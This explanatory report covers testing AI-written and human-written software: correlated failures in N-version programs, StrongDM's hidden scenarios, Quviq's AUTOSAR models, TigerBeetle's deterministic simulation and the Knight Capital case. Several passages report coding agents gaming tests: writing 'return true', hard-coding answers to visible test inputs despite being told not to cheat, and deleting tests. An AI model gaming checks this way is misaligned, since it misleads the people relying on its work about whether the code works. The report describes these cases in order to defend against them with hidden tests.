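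Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests.

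Individually, the programs were very good; six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But as many as eight failed on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

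The result matters for testing as well as voting. Some engineers had proposed running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting every answer the versions agreed on, to avoid working out the right answers. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this, too, depends on the versions failing independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the original specification, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times.

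To calculate how often programs would fail together by chance, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probability that none of the programs fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₄₈)

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all the programs of pᵢ multiplied by the chance that the other 47 pass. The expected number of inputs on which two or more fail is therefore

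1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

This comes to about 115, but Ron and colleagues counted 429. The 21 programs that had any failures form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different coding tools or were in different languages.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a long, flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

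Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

One simple explanation for these figures is that 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake that showed up on 419 inputs. The vote goes wrong on those inputs only in the 5,406 groups that include at least two of the 18. Counting 419 failures for each of these groups and none for the others gives an average of 131, which matches the measured average. If so, voting removed nearly all the mistakes that were peculiar to one program but not the shared one.

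The agents' programs failed much less often than the students', but this is weak evidence that AI writes more reliable code than people do. Ron and colleagues discarded every attempt that didn't pass the acceptance tests, without giving the agent a chance to fix it. Shape of Code also notes that in later experiments people made far fewer errors than the students of 1986.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

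The launch program is a single problem with one well-known trap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured shared failures on 224 programming-contest problems, using 12 models and five languages. The study used problems of medium difficulty and excluded programs that failed three basic tests. In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure was 72% for edge cases, where a tester most needs an independent program to check against.

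A majority vote among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the model helped most, changing the programming language helped little, and asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The models tested were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so today's strongest models may behave differently.

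It is unclear whether better models make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, outside programming, more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed, whereas *Correlated Errors* measured how often models gave the same wrong answer. When two programs are both wrong, differential testing misses the error only if their outputs match, because it flags any difference.

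A more recent result on that measure is discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few options. Still, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 answered 98.4% of the questions correctly.

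An agent's second implementation is therefore worth less as an oracle than it appears to be, especially if the same model wrote both.

### A software factory with hidden tests

StrongDM sells software that controls who may access a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, February 2026) describes how its three-person AI team works. McCarthy, the company's technology chief, writes that the team's rules forbid humans to write or review code. People write specifications and descriptions of what users do, and agents write and revise the code until it performs well enough.

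Some of StrongDM's coding agents got past ordinary tests by writing `return true`, which passes any test that expects the answer "true" but does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match its code. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, each describing a complete task from the user's point of view, and often kept them outside the codebase, where the agents couldn't see them. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration the previous October, compares this to hiring an outside team of aggressive testers.

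Another of Luu's experiments supports hiding tests from agents. He had agents recreate Pandoc, which converts documents between formats, and let them see one set of tests while he scored them on another. Some agents wrote code that recognized particular test inputs and returned the expected outputs, even after he told them not to cheat. Several scored 100% on the visible tests with code that was useless for anything else. When Luu told the agents that hidden tests would decide their score, they did worse on the visible tests and substantially better on the hidden ones.

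Hidden tests lose some of their value with use. If agents keep revising a program until its score on the scenarios rises, they can fit the code to those scenarios without reading them. Newly generated tests, like the Csmith programs that checked the repaired C compiler, avoid this problem because nobody, including the agent, has seen them.

StrongDM's software depends on outside services such as Okta, Slack and Google Drive, which limit how often a program may call them. The team had agents build imitations of six of these services, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real ones. Willison explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the popular libraries that programs use to connect to it. Compatibility with these libraries is a sensible independent check, since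 the agents didn't write them. But this check can't reveal behavior that neither the documentation nor the libraries reflect, and a program that depends on such behavior could pass every scenario and fail at a customer's site.

Some of StrongDM's software contains AI models, so its output varies and a simple pass or fail doesn't always fit. The team instead estimates *satisfaction*, the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, often using an AI model as the judge. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls this circular, because the AI that writes the software and the AI that judges it may have the same blind spots. The measurements of shared errors suggest that this worry is justified, and that a judge from a different model family would reduce the problem but not remove it.

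Satisfaction is also an odd measure for security software, because a user who opens a file that should have been off limits may be satisfied. Unless a scenario describes someone who should be refused access, a high score doesn't measure the failures that matter most. One disastrous run among thousands of good ones would also barely change the average.

McCarthy's statement doesn't include the number of bugs found, missed or shipped, so it can't be used to compare the factory with a team that reviews its code. He suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI per engineer has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this would add about $20,000 a month per engineer, and finds the method much less interesting at that price. A customer who asked how the software had been checked would get a satisfaction score, and Stanford Law School points out that no industry standard defines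 how high that score should be.

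## Automotive: testing Volvo's suppliers against a shared standard

Carmakers can check software against a detailed industry standard, which StrongDM's customers lack. A car contains 50 to 100 small computers that together run about 100 million lines of code. The standard, AUTOSAR (Automotive Open System Architecture), comes from a consortium that includes Toyota, Ford and GM. It defines the *basic software* on each computer, such as the code that sends messages over the car's internal network. AUTOSAR is meant to let a carmaker combine basic software from several suppliers, but Hughes reports in *Certifying your car with Erlang* that Volvo found the software often didn't work together.

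In *Testing AUTOSAR components with QuickCheck*, Arts describes an earlier project that spent more than 30 person-years writing tests by hand and ended in "disaster". AUTOSAR software has thousands of settings, so each test needed its own configuration as well as a series of calls and their expected results. One person could write two to five tests a week, and suppliers often had to adjust a test's configuration before running it.

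Volvo then turned to Quviq, a Swedish company that sells a version of QuickCheck, the random testing tool that John Hughes and Koen Claessen invented. Quviq translated more than 3,000 pages of AUTOSAR specifications into about 20,000 lines of QuickCheck models. Each model is a simplified program that keeps track of what the real software should do. The suppliers wrote their code before AI could write such software, so the project is evidence about human-written code.

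### A model of a queue

The split function always gives the same answer for the same input, but most car software is *stateful*, meaning that the result of a call depends on earlier calls. A test therefore has to be a sequence of calls. Mostowski, Arts and Hughes (2017), in *Modelling of Autosar Libraries for Large Scale Testing*, show how such tests work on a circular buffer, a small AUTOSAR component that stores a queue of items in a fixed block of memory. When the buffer reaches the end of the block, it continues from the beginning, reusing the space left by earlier items.

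The component has three functions. One creates a buffer, *push* adds an item at the back of the queue, and *pop* removes the item at the front. The model represents the queue as an ordinary list. For each function, it also defines how to generate the arguments, what result to expect, how to update the list, and when the call is allowed (the *precondition*). For example, a test may push an item only if the buffer exists and has room.

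QuickCheck first builds a sequence from the model alone. It picks a random call whose precondition holds, updates the list and picks the next call. It then runs the sequence on the real C code and compares the results with the model's. A short sequence for a buffer with two places might look like this:

| Call | Expected result | Model's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| create with 2 places | a new buffer | empty |
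| push 7 | success | 7 |
| push 9 | success | 7, 9 |
| pop | 7 | 9 |
| push 4 | success | 9, 4 |
| pop | 9 | 4 |
| pop | 4 | empty |

The real buffer has to put the 4 where the 7 used to be. If pop didn't go back to the start of the block, the last call would read past the end and probably not return 4. The model can't have this bug because a list has no fixed end.

The real buffer passed thousands of these tests. But because of the precondition, no test pushed an item into a full buffer, so the tests didn't check whether push reports an error when it should.

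Critics of this kind of testing object that writing a model is like writing the program again. Here the model was about as long as the C code, but for the complete set of AUTOSAR libraries that Quviq tested, the models were only 20% to 25% as long as the code.

### Imitating the neighbors

Another AUTOSAR component, the message box, stores messages in the circular buffer. To test the message box on its own, QuickCheck replaces the buffer with an imitation that records every call and returns whatever the model specifies. The test fails if the message box omits a call or passes the wrong data. Imitations can also replace hardware that the test machine doesn't have.

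Testers can also make an imitated component faulty on purpose. Mostowski and colleagues changed one line so that the imitated buffer accepted only 128 items, regardless of the size the message box requested. The fault should have appeared when the message box tried to store a 129th message, but all the tests passed because the generator tended to generate small message boxes and its sequences were too short to fill a large one.

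The researchers therefore had QuickCheck choose sizes from 1 to 256, generate sequences about 50 times as long, and add messages five times as often as it removed them. With these settings, it found the fault after 23 tests.

A rough calculation shows why the last change helped. With five additions for every removal, six calls add four messages on average, so a sequence takes about 190 calls to reach the 129th message. If additions and removals were equally likely, the number of messages would follow a random walk. Starting from an empty queue, the average number of calls needed would then be the square of the distance, or 129² = 16,641.

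QuickCheck shrank the failing sequence from 218 calls to 130. One call creates the message box, 128 fill the buffer, and the last one fails. No shorter sequence can trigger this fault. Finding the failure took about seven seconds on a laptop, but shrinking the sequence took almost six minutes because QuickCheck had to rerun the test after each cut.

### Two messages in the wrong order

One bug Quviq found in a supplier's code involved the CAN bus, a network that connects the computers in a car. Every CAN message has an identifier that also sets its priority, and the message with the lowest number goes first. Standard identifiers have 11 bits and extended ones have 29. The software stores both as 32-bit numbers and sets the top bit to 1 for extended identifiers and 0 for standard ones.

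Arts gives a test that exposes the bug in four steps:

1. Send message 112, which goes out immediately and keeps the bus busy.
2. Send message 113, which has an extended identifier and has to wait.
3. Send message 114, which has a standard identifier and also has to wait.
4. Confirm that message 112 has gone out, so that the software sends the next one.

The next message should have been 113, but the software sent 114 because it compared the stored numbers without removing the flag. With the flag, 113 is stored as 2^31 + 113, which is larger than 114. An urgent message with an extended identifier could therefore wait behind every standard message in the queue.

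The bug appears only when messages with standard and extended identifiers are waiting at the same time. A test that used only standard identifiers would pass, and so would one that used only extended identifiers, because adding 2^31 to every number doesn't change their order. Hughes's *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane* uses such combinations to explain why people can't write enough tests by hand. A program with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features and 161,700 groups of three.

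AUTOSAR lets software stop a group of messages, which should cancel any message in that group that is waiting to be passed on. Another bug, in one supplier's code, meant that stopping one group also canceled a message in a different group. Few people would think to test for that, but a random generator routinely tries unrelated calls together.

### Two hundred problems, half of them in the standard

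Quviq tested about a million lines of code from six suppliers and found some 200 problems, about 100 of them in the AUTOSAR standard itself. In *Testing AUTOSAR software with QuickCheck*, Arts, Hughes and colleagues (2015) judged the method more efficient, more effective and more correct than the earlier manual approach. These claims come from people who sell the tool, and they don't include how many of the problems could have endangered anyone. But Arts reports that when Quviq tested code from three suppliers that had already been through testing, each supplier accepted some of the differences as bugs. Other differences were deliberate.

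The suppliers asked to see the test suite in advance. Hughes replied that there wasn't one, because QuickCheck generates the tests as it goes. Suppliers therefore couldn't do what some of Luu's agents did and fit their code to the tests.

When a generated test fails, shrinking tends to reduce many different failures to the same simple bug, which then hides the others. Quviq therefore added switches to its models. Each switch made the model accept a known bug, so that testing could move on to the next. Quviq then used an automatic tool to remove these exceptions from the finished models.

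When a supplier's code behaved differently from a model, either could be wrong. Quviq went back to the standard and, if that didn't settle it, asked Volvo. Hughes gives an example of a rule that was hard to interpret. When a certain timer runs out, the software "shall optionally call the function Nm_TxTimeoutException once". It isn't clear who decides whether to make the call. "Once" could mean once each time the timer runs out, once after each restart or once each time the car is switched on. Two suppliers could follow this rule in good faith and still produce software that behaves differently.

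AUTOSAR's official tests also had mistakes. Quviq compared its models with six published tests for the CAN bus and found that three were wrong because they overlooked one way of recovering from a transmission problem. A single CAN test can involve five separate specifications, and no document described in detail how all the parts should behave together, so the test writers had to work that out in their heads.

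### Ambiguity when AI writes the code

Ambiguity in a specification could do more harm when AI writes the code. Quviq noticed some of the ambiguities in AUTOSAR because suppliers had interpreted the same passage differently. If every supplier used the same AI model, their programs might all follow one interpretation, just as many of the AI-written missile programs shared one mistake. Comparing the programs would then not reveal the ambiguity, and neither would testing them against properties inferred by the same model. The problem might appear only when the new code had to work with an older component that followed a different interpretation.

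An engineer who is unsure can also ask a colleague or look at existing code. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes an effort to write a precise mathematical specification for software at the truck maker Scania that warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. The written requirements were poor and depended on unwritten Scania conventions, so the researchers studied the existing program to resolve the ambiguities. The researchers point out that an AI may not have an existing program to study.

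They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o write this program and another, which blocks a truck's gearbox when the engine is in danger of running too fast. The requirements for the gearbox program were mostly in pseudocode, which is more precise than English. Both of the Sonnet versions reported for the gearbox were mathematically proven to meet the specification and passed every other check. GPT-4o's version was also proven to meet the specification, but it broke some of the MISRA rules, which restrict how programmers use C in critical systems. Scania's own version broke some of these rules too, although the researchers think this is because the company has adapted the rules, not because the code is unsafe.

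The proof tool took about eight seconds to prove Scania's version of the steering-fluid program correct, but it ran out of time after ten minutes on all three AI-written versions. A timeout doesn't mean the code is wrong, and the steering program was the more complicated of the two. The result fits the idea that AI does worse with vague requirements, but six runs on two programs are too few to establish it.

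### AI-written cruise control

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes how a small AI model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote code for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. The model could run on the researchers' own computer, which matters to carmakers that don't want to send their code elsewhere.

The AI had to revise its C++ code until it passed four kinds of check. The first confirmed that the main function had the right name and place, and the second that the code compiled. The third looked for common errors and violations of the MISRA rules. The fourth was a set of unit tests, and the AI didn't see the details of any failure, to keep it from writing code to fit the tests. Over three independent runs, the AI needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass all four, and about half of these were for the unit tests.

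Each finished program then drove a simulated car behind another whose behavior varied at random. The target distance was 10 meters, and all three programs mostly kept it between 8 and 12. The researchers also required acceleration and braking to stay below 5 m/s² except in an emergency, and none of the programs braked harder than that.

These checks are weaker than they sound. A program that never brakes also satisfies the braking limit, so only the distance check would show that it was dangerous. And whether 10 meters is a safe distance depends on speed. The researchers took a rule from the international standard for cruise control, which sets the minimum distance as

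max(c, τ · v)

Here c is a fixed minimum distance, v is the car's speed and τ is a minimum time gap. If τ were one second, 10 meters would be enough only up to 10 meters per second, or 36 km/h. At 100 km/h the car would need almost 28 meters. A test that checked only for a distance of about 10 meters would pass a program that let the car follow far too closely on a motorway.

Three programs from one small model can't show how often AI-written cruise control fails. Volvo Cars was involved in a similar study, *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues had six models write cruise control and a function that steers around obstacles, and asked 11 experts at two carmakers to assess their code-generation tool. The models included GPT-4 and Codellama, which are now several generations old.

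### Larger studies in 2026

A larger study, *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026), comes from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. The researchers had AI models write new versions of 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and counted how often each version broke rules based on car-industry coding standards. In C, the best AI configuration broke 1.22 rules per function, compared with 2.45 for the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped.

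The AI-written code wasn't necessarily safer. The checker looked for patterns in the text, such as a test that a pointer is valid before the function uses it. Engineers often leave this test out because another part of the program already guarantees the pointer is valid, but the checker counted the omission as a violation. The AI added such tests everywhere, which improved its score but can make a program larger and its timing harder to predict. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code broke fewer coding rules than any AI's.

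Zinovyeva and colleagues gave the tool to nine developers for two weeks, and only one reported that the code it generated always followed the rules. The researchers didn't test whether the AI-written functions compiled or worked.

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) did test whether the code worked, though not on cars. Seven AI models wrote control software for five simulated devices, including a tank that fills and drains. Each model tried each task three times under each of four conditions, making 420 runs in total. The conditions ranged from a single attempt without feedback to detailed reports of what had gone wrong.

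In the most realistic condition, the agent received a plain-English description, wrote and tested its program, and decided when to submit it. Hidden tests then ran the program against a simulation of the device and checked, for example, how the program responded when a sensor stopped sending new readings. GPT-5.4 passed most often but failed some runs, and the smaller models did much worse.

The researchers made sure that every hidden test followed from the description. This is fair to the agents, but it removes the kind of ambiguity that Quviq found in AUTOSAR, so failure rates on real specifications could well be higher.

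### What the standards require

ISO 26262 is the main standard for preventing faults in a car's electronics and software from hurting people. Its software part recommends methods such as testing against requirements, injecting faults and measuring coverage, more strongly where a failure would be more dangerous. It does not list fuzzing among the methods for testing individual units of software. The 2018 edition, which ISO confirmed as current in 2024 (ISO, 2018), is older than today's coding agents and has no special rules for AI-written code, so the ordinary rules apply.

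Another part of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools, based on whether a tool could introduce an error and whether anyone would notice. A coding agent fits this approach poorly because its output isn't reproducible. Independent tests of everything it writes would reduce the need to trust the agent. ISO is revising this part, and comments on a working draft closed in March 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL listed AI among the topics the next edition needs to cover, but didn't expect that edition before 2027.

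ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers protection against attacks. It mentions fuzzing, but *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices* (Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the standard recommends test methods only at a very high level. The standard also has no specific rules for AI-written code. The legal obligation to test comes from a United Nations regulation, R155, which applies in markets including Europe, Japan and South Korea. Authorities must refuse to approve a vehicle unless the carmaker has shown by testing that its security measures work. The regulation largely leaves the choice of tests to the industry.

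A planned companion to ISO/SAE 21434 will give more detailed guidance on security testing, but it won't be binding, according to the automotive engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2025). Standards for AI coding tools are at an even earlier stage. In March 2026 ISO/IEC registered a proposal for a general description of what generative AI tools can do in software engineering, which would apply to all industries.

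## Finance: simulating failures in a payments database

Quviq tested one piece of a car's software at a time and imitated the pieces around it. Testing a payments database requires a bigger imitation, because the database usually runs on several computers that each hold a copy of the accounts, so that payments can continue if one fails. The copies have to agree, and the bugs that make them disagree often appear only when a message arrives late or a machine crashes at a particular moment. A test on real machines may never produce that timing. If it does, the timing will be slightly different on the next run and the bug may not reappear.

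### Driving every accident from one number

Deterministic simulation avoids this problem by running all the computers inside a single program that controls everything that could vary. It works in five steps:

1. Developers replace the clock, the network and the disk with simulated versions, and leave the rest of the database's code as it is. Simulated time can run much faster than real time, so a ten-second wait takes almost no time.
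2. Every random choice comes from one random number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same series of choices.
3. Those choices determine which requests arrive and which faults occur, such as a lost message, a crash or a damaged file.
4. During the run, the simulator checks *invariants*, which are properties that must hold at every moment.
5. If a check fails, the simulator reports the seed. A developer who starts it again with that seed gets the same events in the same order, as many times as necessary.

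The ideal subject for a property test is a function whose result depends only on its input. Eaton (2024) describes a system spread over several machines as about as far from this ideal as possible. Simulation makes the whole system behave much like such a function, with the seed as its input.

A seed reliably reproduces a failure only with the version of the code that failed, because changed code may use the random numbers in a different order. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* therefore tells developers to replay a failure from the seed and the exact version. A replay that passes after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because the simulated crash may now happen at a harmless moment.

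The method became well known through the database FoundationDB. One of its developers, quoted by Willison (2024), recalls that the team wrote the simulator before starting on the database. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports tens of thousands of simulations a night. It estimates the total at the equivalent of a trillion hours of processor time, but this figure gives extra weight to runs with unusually severe failures. The engineers competed to invent the failure that exposed the hardest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", disconnects a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds, then reconnects them one by one in a different random order. The developers also tested on real hardware.

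### A payment that arrives twice

Suppose Ada has $100 and Ben has $50, and Ada sends Ben $20. The database saves both new balances to disk, then crashes before confirming the payment. Ada's app gets no reply, so it resends the request after the database restarts.

To avoid paying twice, the database gives every transfer an ID and keeps two lists of the IDs it has already handled, one for money leaving accounts and one for money arriving. But the programmer saved only the first list to disk. The second was in memory, so the crash erased it. When the request arrives again, the database skips the withdrawal from Ada's account and repeats the deposit into Ben's. The first column of figures shows the result:

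| | Only the outgoing list on disk | Both lists in memory | Both lists on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Ada 100, Ben 50 | Ada 100, Ben 50 | Ada 100, Ben 50 |
| After the first request | Ada 80, Ben 70 | Ada 80, Ben 70 | Ada 80, Ben 70 |
| After the crash and the second request | Ada 80, Ben 90 | Ada 60, Ben 90 | Ada 80, Ben 70 |
| Total | 170 | 150 | 150 |

Transfers only move money, so the total must stay at $150. The simulator finds $170 and reports the seed. It takes both faults to cause this error, because the crash leaves one list missing and the repeated request then isn't caught there.

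Someone might try to fix the bug with the second design, which keeps both lists in memory. The total is then correct and the test passes, but Ada has paid twice. Catching this takes a stronger invariant, such as a rule that each transfer ID may change the balances only once. Only the third design satisfies both invariants.

### TigerBeetle's simulator

TigerBeetle is an accounting database that stores only accounts and the transfers between them. It runs on several machines called *replicas*. One replica, the primary, decides the order of requests, and the others carry them out in that order. The company behind TigerBeetle promises *strict serializability*, which means that the results look as if the database handled requests one at a time, and that a request sent after another has finished never takes effect before it.

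TigerBeetle's simulator, the VOPR, runs the production code through several hundred batches of operations at a time. Meanwhile it loses and reorders messages, cuts replicas off from each other, crashes and restarts them, sets their clocks wrong and corrupts what they read from or write to disk. StrongDM's imitations of Slack and Okta serve a similar purpose, but they simulate outside services rather than the machines that run the software, as TigerBeetle does.

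According to TigerBeetle's *October in TigerLand* (2024), the company runs the VOPR day and night on 1,000 processor cores, each simulating time about 700 times faster than real time. That comes to about 1,900 simulated years every day.

Faults also occur far more often in a simulator than in service. Suppose the database in the example spends 1% of its time between saving a transfer and confirming it, and crashes once a month. A crash would happen in that gap about once every eight years. A simulator that crashed the database once a minute would need about 100 simulated minutes on average, which would take less than nine seconds at 700 times normal speed.

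TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) explains the invariants. Whenever a replica commits a request, the simulator checks that the request matches what any other replica has committed at the same position. It also checks that the replicas' stored data is identical, byte for byte. These are *safety* invariants, which state that something bad never happens. Looking inside each replica matters because the database can answer every customer correctly while one of its three replicas is stuck, and customers would notice only when a second one failed.

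Other invariants concern *liveness*, which means that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every request. The simulator used to test liveness poorly because all its faults were temporary. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) gives an example with three replicas. Replica A had lost entries 5 and 6 from its log, but B still had entry 6 and C still had entry 5. To spread the work, A alternated its requests between B and C, and it happened to request entry 5 from B and entry 6 from C every time. This could have continued forever, but the simulator always restarted each replica eventually, which reset the order of the requests and hid the bug.

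TigerBeetle's developers therefore added a second stage. After a period of random faults, the simulator picks enough replicas to keep the database running, repairs them and the connections between them, and makes every other failure permanent. The healthy replicas must then finish all outstanding work. This stage exposed the bug with the log entries.

### What Jepsen found

Jepsen, which tests databases by running them on real machines and causing faults, examined TigerBeetle in late 2024 and early 2025. TigerBeetle paid for the work. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) describes how the tests compared the database's answers with those of a separate model, more than 1,600 lines long, that Jepsen wrote from the documentation. The tests found seven crashes, two cases of wrong results and some severe slowdowns.

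One of the two wrong results was trivial and affected only a feature added for Jepsen's tests. The other was a serious bug that left transfers out of search results. In one case, Jepsen recorded a transfer, searched for it a few minutes later and got an empty list. The money was still in the right place, but a bank using the search to reconcile its books could have concluded that the payment never happened.

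The bug affected only searches with more than one condition, such as finding all transfers from a certain account with a certain label. For each condition, the database has a sorted list of matching transfers, and it looks for transfers that appear in every list. If the next entry is transfer 10 in one list and transfer 500 in another, it can skip ahead to 500 in the first list. After a skip, a faulty check sometimes ended the search too early.

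Four of TigerBeetle's fuzzers ran searches, including the VOPR. Two never combined conditions. The other two did, but TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that their generator prepared a few searches in advance and made every transfer match every field of exactly one search. The lists for a search therefore always had the same entries in the same places, and the database never had to skip. The developers chose this scheme so they could check the number of results without writing a full model of the search.

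TigerBeetle moved the VOPR to 1,000 cores in October 2024. That December, one of Jepsen's runs triggered the bug in under five minutes without injecting any faults. After the developers rewrote the fuzzer to create random transfers and compare the results with a detailed model, it also found the bug easily.

The VOPR missed two of the crashes for a similar reason, which lay in the faults it generated. It damaged whole sectors of the disk, while Jepsen also flipped single bits. The database survived the heavier damage more easily because a damaged sector fails its checksum and the database repairs it from another replica. But the checksums left out some unused space that should contain only zeros. When Jepsen flipped a bit there, the checksum passed, a later check found the 1 among the zeros, and the server shut down.

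Three more crashes happened during upgrades, which TigerBeetle had no generated tests for. The remaining two were in the Java client, the code that a customer's program uses to connect to the database. The VOPR covers the core that all the clients share but not the thin layer written for each language. It also replaces the real network and disk code rather than running it. TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) describes a second test system that runs the finished programs over a real network and interferes with the traffic. This system can't replay a run exactly, but it found two bugs in its first four months.

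The slowdowns broke no safety rule, so no money would have gone missing. But when Jepsen shut down one of three machines under heavy load, requests that had taken at most 50 milliseconds took around 100 seconds, and this continued for almost 1,000 seconds until the machine came back. A shop can't make a customer wait 100 seconds to pay. The replicas passed messages around a ring, so one stopped replica delayed those after it. TigerBeetle has since redesigned the ring and added simulations that measure speed.

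In one Jepsen test run, TigerBeetle lost five transfers it had already confirmed. The testers had reformatted a replica's disk and let the other replicas refill it, because TigerBeetle had no documented way to replace a machine whose disk was destroyed. TigerBeetle's developers already knew that reformatting was unsafe, and later added a proper recovery command.

By version 0.16.45, they had dealt with everything except the design decision to have the client retry a request forever instead of reporting an error. An app that stops waiting gets no confirmation of whether its payment went through. It can safely try again with the same transfer ID, but if it creates a new ID, the customer may pay twice. No test of the database would show this, because the database treats transfers with different IDs as separate payments.

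Kingsbury found no other violation of strict serializability and credits much of this to TigerBeetle's own testing. Several of the crashes came from overcautious *assertions*, which are checks that stop the program when something looks wrong. TigerBeetle has more than 6,000 of them and leaves them on in production, on the principle that a stopped database is better than a wrong balance. Kingsbury considers this a reasonable compromise for financial records.

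All of this evidence comes from a database that simulation specialists designed for simulation from the beginning. Kingsbury's report doesn't mention AI-written code. An agent could use the same method, but it would also have to write the generator and the invariants, and TigerBeetle's experts left gaps in both.

### Simulation as a service

In most software, unlike TigerBeetle, developers can't easily replace the clock, and threads running at the same time may finish in a different order on every run. Antithesis, which FoundationDB veteran Will Wilson co-founded in 2018, sells a system that simulates the computer instead of changing the program. Ordinary software can run inside it with controlled timing and faults, and the company can replay any failure exactly.

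The disadvantage, according to TigerBeetle, is that such a service tests software from the outside and doesn't check the internal rules that TigerBeetle's own simulator checks. Someone still has to supply the properties, such as the rule that the total must stay at $150.

Antithesis argues that AI has made its service more necessary. In April 2026 Antithesis (2026) announced tools that let coding agents run simulations and correct their own code, alerting a developer only when an agent can't fix an error. The company says agents sometimes cheat by deleting tests, so the check has to be outside their control. It has an interest in saying so, but Luu and StrongDM saw agents cheat in similar ways. The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* cites corporate officers who say demand for this kind of testing is rising as companies build more applications with AI.

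Most of the evidence that the service works comes from the company. Antithesis' *Verifying that AI-developed software actually works* (2026), an advertisement for a product demonstration, credits the service with finding more than 75 severe bugs at the database maker MongoDB that all other testing had missed. It also promises 40 times faster checking of changes at Confluent and 10 times faster releases at Turso. The figures don't separate AI-written from human-written code, and the advertisement doesn't define "severe" or give the number of false reports.

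There is little independent evidence of how well Antithesis works. In *Startup Antithesis turns years of real-world chaos into hours of simulated mayhem*, Lazarus (2026) names the trading firm Jane Street and the Ethereum network as users and cites a *Forbes* count of about 40 clients, but gives no count of bugs. Jane Street also led a $105 million investment in Antithesis, which shows that a demanding customer values the service but also gives that customer a financial stake in the company's success. Jepsen has run its TigerBeetle tests inside Antithesis, but Kingsbury describes those experiments as early-stage and reports no results.

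Keefer (2026), an Antithesis employee, is more cautious than the advertisement. In the talk *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, Keefer describes asking an AI model for the fastest possible program to pack items into bins. The request didn't require the best packing, and the resulting program only approximates it. A property test that compared the program with a slow, exact one would have made the requirement clear. Keefer admits that the talk's examples, including this one, were easy to specify, and that how to handle messier software is still an open question.

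### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. People wrote the code, but the same things could go wrong with AI-written code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events in enough detail to work out which mistakes generated tests could have caught.

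Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

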